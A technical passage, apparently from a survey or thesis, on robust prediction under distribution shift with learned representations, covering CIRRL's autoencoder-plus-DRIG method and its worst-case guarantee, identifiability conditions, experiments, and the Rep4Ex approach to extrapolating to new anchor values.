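As $b$ runs through all vectors, so does $N^\top b$. The linear predictors on the learned representation are therefore the same functions as the linear predictors on the true one, and have the same risk under every shift. In the income example, a learned code $3\log x + 5$ gets the coefficient 0.4 instead of 1.2, and the predictions are the same. A ridge or lasso penalty in the second step would break this equivalence, because the penalty depends on the size of the coefficients.

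If the learned code is instead $Z^3$, a nonlinear distortion of $Z$, it contains the same information, but no linear function of it equals $1.2Z$, and shifts no longer act on it additively.

The same calculation would extend the guarantee of CVaR anchor regression to a learned representation, but Londschien's paper does not make this connection. The unknown constant $m$ needs care because, with $\alpha < 1$, centring the data first and including an intercept in the covariates and the anchors can give different predictors, which are robust to different sets of shifts. In ordinary anchor regression, both give the same result.

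### CIRRL

CIRRL (Causality-Inspired Robustness via Representation Learning), by Sola and colleagues, combines a learned representation with DRIG. It uses the latent model above, with $\delta^e$ as the shift in environment $e$. The shift is random, so it can change both means and variances. It can also act directly on the outcome. The reference environment has no shift.

The first step learns the representation with an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that compresses the covariates into a short code and reconstructs them from it. The encoder computes the code, and the decoder takes the code and random noise and produces a reconstruction. Sola and colleagues use an autoencoder developed by Shen and Meinshausen, with the loss

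$$\mathbb{E}\,\|X - \mathrm{dec}(\mathrm{enc}(X), \xi)\| - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathrm{dec}(\mathrm{enc}(X), \xi) - \mathrm{dec}(\mathrm{enc}(X), \xi')\| ,$$

where $\xi$ and $\xi'$ are independent noise. The first term is the distance between an observation and its reconstruction. The second rewards variety among reconstructions from the same code. For a fixed encoder, the loss is smallest when the reconstructions have the same distribution as the real observations with that code.

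A third network, the prior, takes the environment label and outputs the mean and scale of a Gaussian distribution. A second loss of the same form, with a weight of 0.1, pulls the codes from each environment towards that environment's Gaussian. The codes over all environments then follow a mixture of Gaussians. This step does not use the outcome.

The second step subtracts the reference means from the codes and the outcomes and applies DRIG. Let $G^e$ be the second moment of the centred codes in environment $e$, and let $c^e$ be the mean product of codes and outcome. Setting the gradient of the DRIG loss to zero gives

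$$\hat b_\gamma = \Big(G^0 + \gamma\sum_e \omega^e (G^e - G^0)\Big)^{-1}\Big(c^0 + \gamma\sum_e \omega^e (c^e - c^0)\Big).$$

(The paper's formula also has the reference outcomes in the last sum, which appears to be a misprint.) A user can therefore try many values of $\gamma$ without retraining the networks.

### The finite-strength theorem

With exact affine recovery, the DRIG loss on the codes equals the worst-case risk over the set

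$$C^\gamma = \Big\{ v : \mathbb{E}[vv^\top] \preceq \gamma \sum_e \omega^e\, \mathbb{E}\big[\delta^e \delta^{e\top}\big] \Big\}$$

for every coefficient vector. This is the guarantee of linear anchor regression, with latent shifts in place of the anchor's effects. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* names such an embedding as the one nonlinear setting in which the guarantee holds.

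Sola and colleagues also give a proof that the CIRRL predictor has the smallest worst-case risk among all square-integrable functions of the covariates, not just linear functions of the codes. They assume that the noise and the shifts have elliptical distributions, such as the Gaussian, and restrict the mean of the shift. Their proof shows that a linear predictor is best for each shift separately, but omits a step needed to conclude the same for the worst case.

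When the noise is Gaussian, this step has a short proof. Let $v^*$ be a mean-zero Gaussian shift whose second moment equals the upper limit of $C^\gamma$. Every linear predictor's risk under $v^*$ equals its worst-case risk. Under $v^*$, the latent variables and the outcome are jointly Gaussian, so the best predictor of any kind is linear in the codes and is the CIRRL predictor. Any other function has at least as much risk under $v^*$, so its worst-case risk is at least as high as CIRRL's. The proof does not require the other shifts in the set to be elliptical.

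The guarantee rests on the following conditions:

- The encoder recovers $\phi^*$ exactly up to an affine map, which also requires the right number of latent variables.
- The outcome and the latent variables obey linear equations, and these equations do not change at test time.
- Shifts add to the latent variables and the outcome, and are independent of the noise.
- The training data include a reference environment without a shift.
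- The test shift lies in $C^\gamma$, so its directions must have occurred in training.

The second condition is restrictive because the outcome must be linear in the latent variables, even though the covariates can depend on them nonlinearly. If $Y$ depends on $Z^2$, adding $Z^2$ as another latent variable does not help, because shifts do not act on it additively.

For the first condition, Sola and colleagues rely on published identifiability results. A lemma by Kivva and colleagues shows that the distribution of the covariates determines that of the latent variables up to an affine map if the latent variables follow a mixture of Gaussians and the true decoder, which maps latent variables to covariates, is piecewise affine. As Sola and colleagues state it, the lemma concerns the distribution of $Z$, whereas the theorem needs the encoder itself to be affine in $\phi^*$.

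*Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (2022) proves the other result. If the true decoder is an injective polynomial, the learned decoder is a polynomial of the same degree and the reconstruction is perfect, then the learned codes are an affine function of the true latent variables. Roughly, this is because a nonlinear relation between the codes and the latent variables would make the degrees of the two decoders differ. If some environments also fix one latent variable at a constant value, that variable can be recovered on its own up to shift and scale, which is more than CIRRL needs.

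### When the recovery is only approximate

A trained encoder will not be exactly affine in $\phi^*$. Sola and colleagues do not analyse this case or give finite-sample bounds on the worst-case risk.

The size of the effect depends on where the encoder is wrong. Suppose that, after an affine correction, the codes are $Z + h(Z)$ with a small error $h$. By the triangle inequality, the risk of a linear predictor under any shift $v$ in $C^\gamma$ satisfies

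$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_v\big[(Y - b^\top(Z + h(Z)))^2\big]} \;\le\; \sqrt{L_\gamma(b)} + \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_v\big[(b^\top h(Z))^2\big]} ,$$

where $L_\gamma(b)$ is the loss computed on the true latent variables. The last term involves the encoder's error on the shifted data, which can be much larger than its error in training. Let $Z$ be a standard normal variable in training and let $h(z) = 0.01z^3$. The mean square of this error is 0.0015 in training. It rises to 0.24 if the mean of $Z$ shifts to 3 and to 6.8 if the mean shifts to 6.

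The Gaussian latent variables can take any value, so unlimited training data would reveal the encoder's error everywhere. In a finite sample, few observations lie far from the centre, so the encoder's accuracy there depends on how the network extrapolates. The impossibility results for functions outside the training support therefore also apply to the encoder in practice.

Buchholz and Schölkopf (2024), in *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning*, offer a possible starting point for a theory of approximate recovery. They show that the data determine the decoder up to a linear map and small errors when the decoder is close to a local isometry, a map that bends the latent space without stretching it, like rolling up a sheet of paper. Their result is about recovering the representation, and a robustness bound would also have to control the errors under shifts.

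### CIRRL in experiments

Sola and colleagues simulated two latent variables and turned them into ten covariates with a random polynomial. The training data came from one reference environment and four shifted ones, each with 2,000 observations. They compared CIRRL with two neural networks of similar architecture, one trained in the ordinary way and the other with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which is designed to learn a representation on which the same predictor is optimal in every environment.

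Sola and colleagues generated the test shifts with $\eta$ times the average second moment of the training shifts, which puts them at the edge of the set that CIRRL covers for $\gamma = \eta$. In the paper's plots, CIRRL had a lower test error than both ordinary training and IRM. IRM did worse than ordinary training, and they suggest this is because it protects against unlimited shifts while the test shifts were limited. CIRRL's error also rose when $\gamma$ was too large, as the theory predicts. The autoencoder's loss stopped improving at two code dimensions, the true number.

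This experiment does not exactly meet the assumptions of either identifiability result. The true decoder is polynomial rather than piecewise affine, and the learned decoder is a neural network rather than a polynomial. The good experimental results suggest that approximate recovery can be enough at these shift sizes.

In a second version, the test data came from a skewed $\chi^2$ distribution, and CIRRL still did well compared with the alternatives. Sola and colleagues infer that the elliptical assumption is not essential. The algebra supports this, since the risk of a linear predictor depends on the shift only through its second moment.

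The real-data test uses the single-cell task from the comparison of anchor regression with the CvM penalty. The training data are 11,485 untreated cells and ten environments of 100 to 500 treated cells. The loss curve did not show a clear number of latent variables, so Sola and colleagues chose a value just above two, the most plausible number.

CIRRL generally had lower errors than ordinary training and IRM, especially at larger $\gamma$, and its performance levelled off above $\gamma = 10$. However, the paper does not compare CIRRL with DRIG applied directly to the nine genes. Linear DRIG does well on these data, with a lower worst-case error than anchor regression both in the study by Shen and colleagues and in the comparison by Yang and colleagues with all ten interventions. The experiment therefore shows that CIRRL works better than standard neural networks, but not whether the learned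 representation improves on linear DRIG.

### Rep4Ex: extrapolating to new anchor values

Saengkyongam, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation*, use a learned representation for a different purpose. They want to predict the average outcome when someone sets the anchor to a value that never occurred in training, for example a dose higher than any so far. They call the task Rep4Ex, and their model is

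$$Z = M_0 A + V, \qquad X = g_0(Z), \qquad Y = \ell(Z) + U,$$

where the anchor $A$ is independent of $(U, V)$, while $U$ and $V$ may depend on each other through hidden causes. Both $g_0$ and $\ell$ can be nonlinear, but the anchor must act linearly on the latent variables and cannot affect the outcome directly. With $X$ in place of $Z$ in the outcome equation and no hidden representation, this would be the model of boosted control functions.

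Regressing the outcome on the anchor gives no information about new anchor values, but the latent variables do. Because the noise $V$ can take any value, latent values that are typical at a new anchor value already occur in training, though possibly rarely, so the training data determine $\ell$ everywhere.

To find the representation, Saengkyongam and colleagues use the linear effect of the anchor. They regress the codes $\phi(X)$ linearly on $A$ and require the remainder to have mean zero at every anchor value:

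$$\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(X) - (WA + \alpha) \mid A\big] = 0 .$$

This condition resembles the anchor penalty, but it applies to the codes and allows their mean to vary linearly with the anchor. A constant code would satisfy it, so the encoder must also be invertible. Under smoothness conditions on $g_0$ and on the distribution of $V$, an encoder satisfies both requirements exactly when it recovers the latent variables up to an affine map. The theorem needs at least as many anchors as latent variables, and the anchor values must fill a region, which rules out categorical anchors such as hospital labels.

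The method has four steps:

1. Train an autoencoder with a kernel penalty that is zero when the condition above holds.
2. Regress the codes on the anchor to get $W$, $\alpha$ and the remainder $\hat V = \phi(X) - (WA + \alpha)$.
3. Fit the outcome as a sum $\nu(\phi(X)) + \psi(\hat V)$, where the second function captures the hidden confounding.
4. For a new anchor value $a$, average $\nu(Wa + \alpha + \hat V)$ over the training observations and correct the constant so that the average fitted outcome in training is right.

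Recovering $Z$ up to an affine map is also enough here. If the codes are $HZ + c$, the function $\nu$ replaces $\ell$ and undoes the affine map, and $W = HM_0$ moves the codes in the matching direction.

In simulations with ten covariates and two or four latent variables, the codes explained almost all the variance of the true latent variables once the anchor had a strong enough effect. An ordinary autoencoder and a variational one, which lack the linearity condition, did much worse. In a second simulation, Saengkyongam and colleagues trained on anchor values between −1 and 1 in each coordinate and tested on values between −3 and −1. With 2, 4 and 10 latent variables, their method's error was much lower than that of a neural network fitted to the anchor alone, and about the same as when the true latent variables were used. The neural network was a weak baseline because it ignored the covariates,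 and all the data were synthetic.

Rep4Ex allows nonlinear outcomes but gives no bound on the error over a set of shifts, so it is not a replacement for CIRRL.

| | CIRRL | Rep4Ex |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Linear in the latent variables | Any function of the latent variables, plus noise |
| Training information | Environment labels, one of them a reference | Continuous anchors |
| Direct shifts in the outcome | Allowed | Not allowed |
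| Needed at test time | Covariates | The new anchor value |
| Prediction | Each individual's outcome | The average outcome; for individuals, covariates too |
| Guarantee | Smallest worst-case risk over shifts limited by $\gamma$ | Correct average at any new anchor value |
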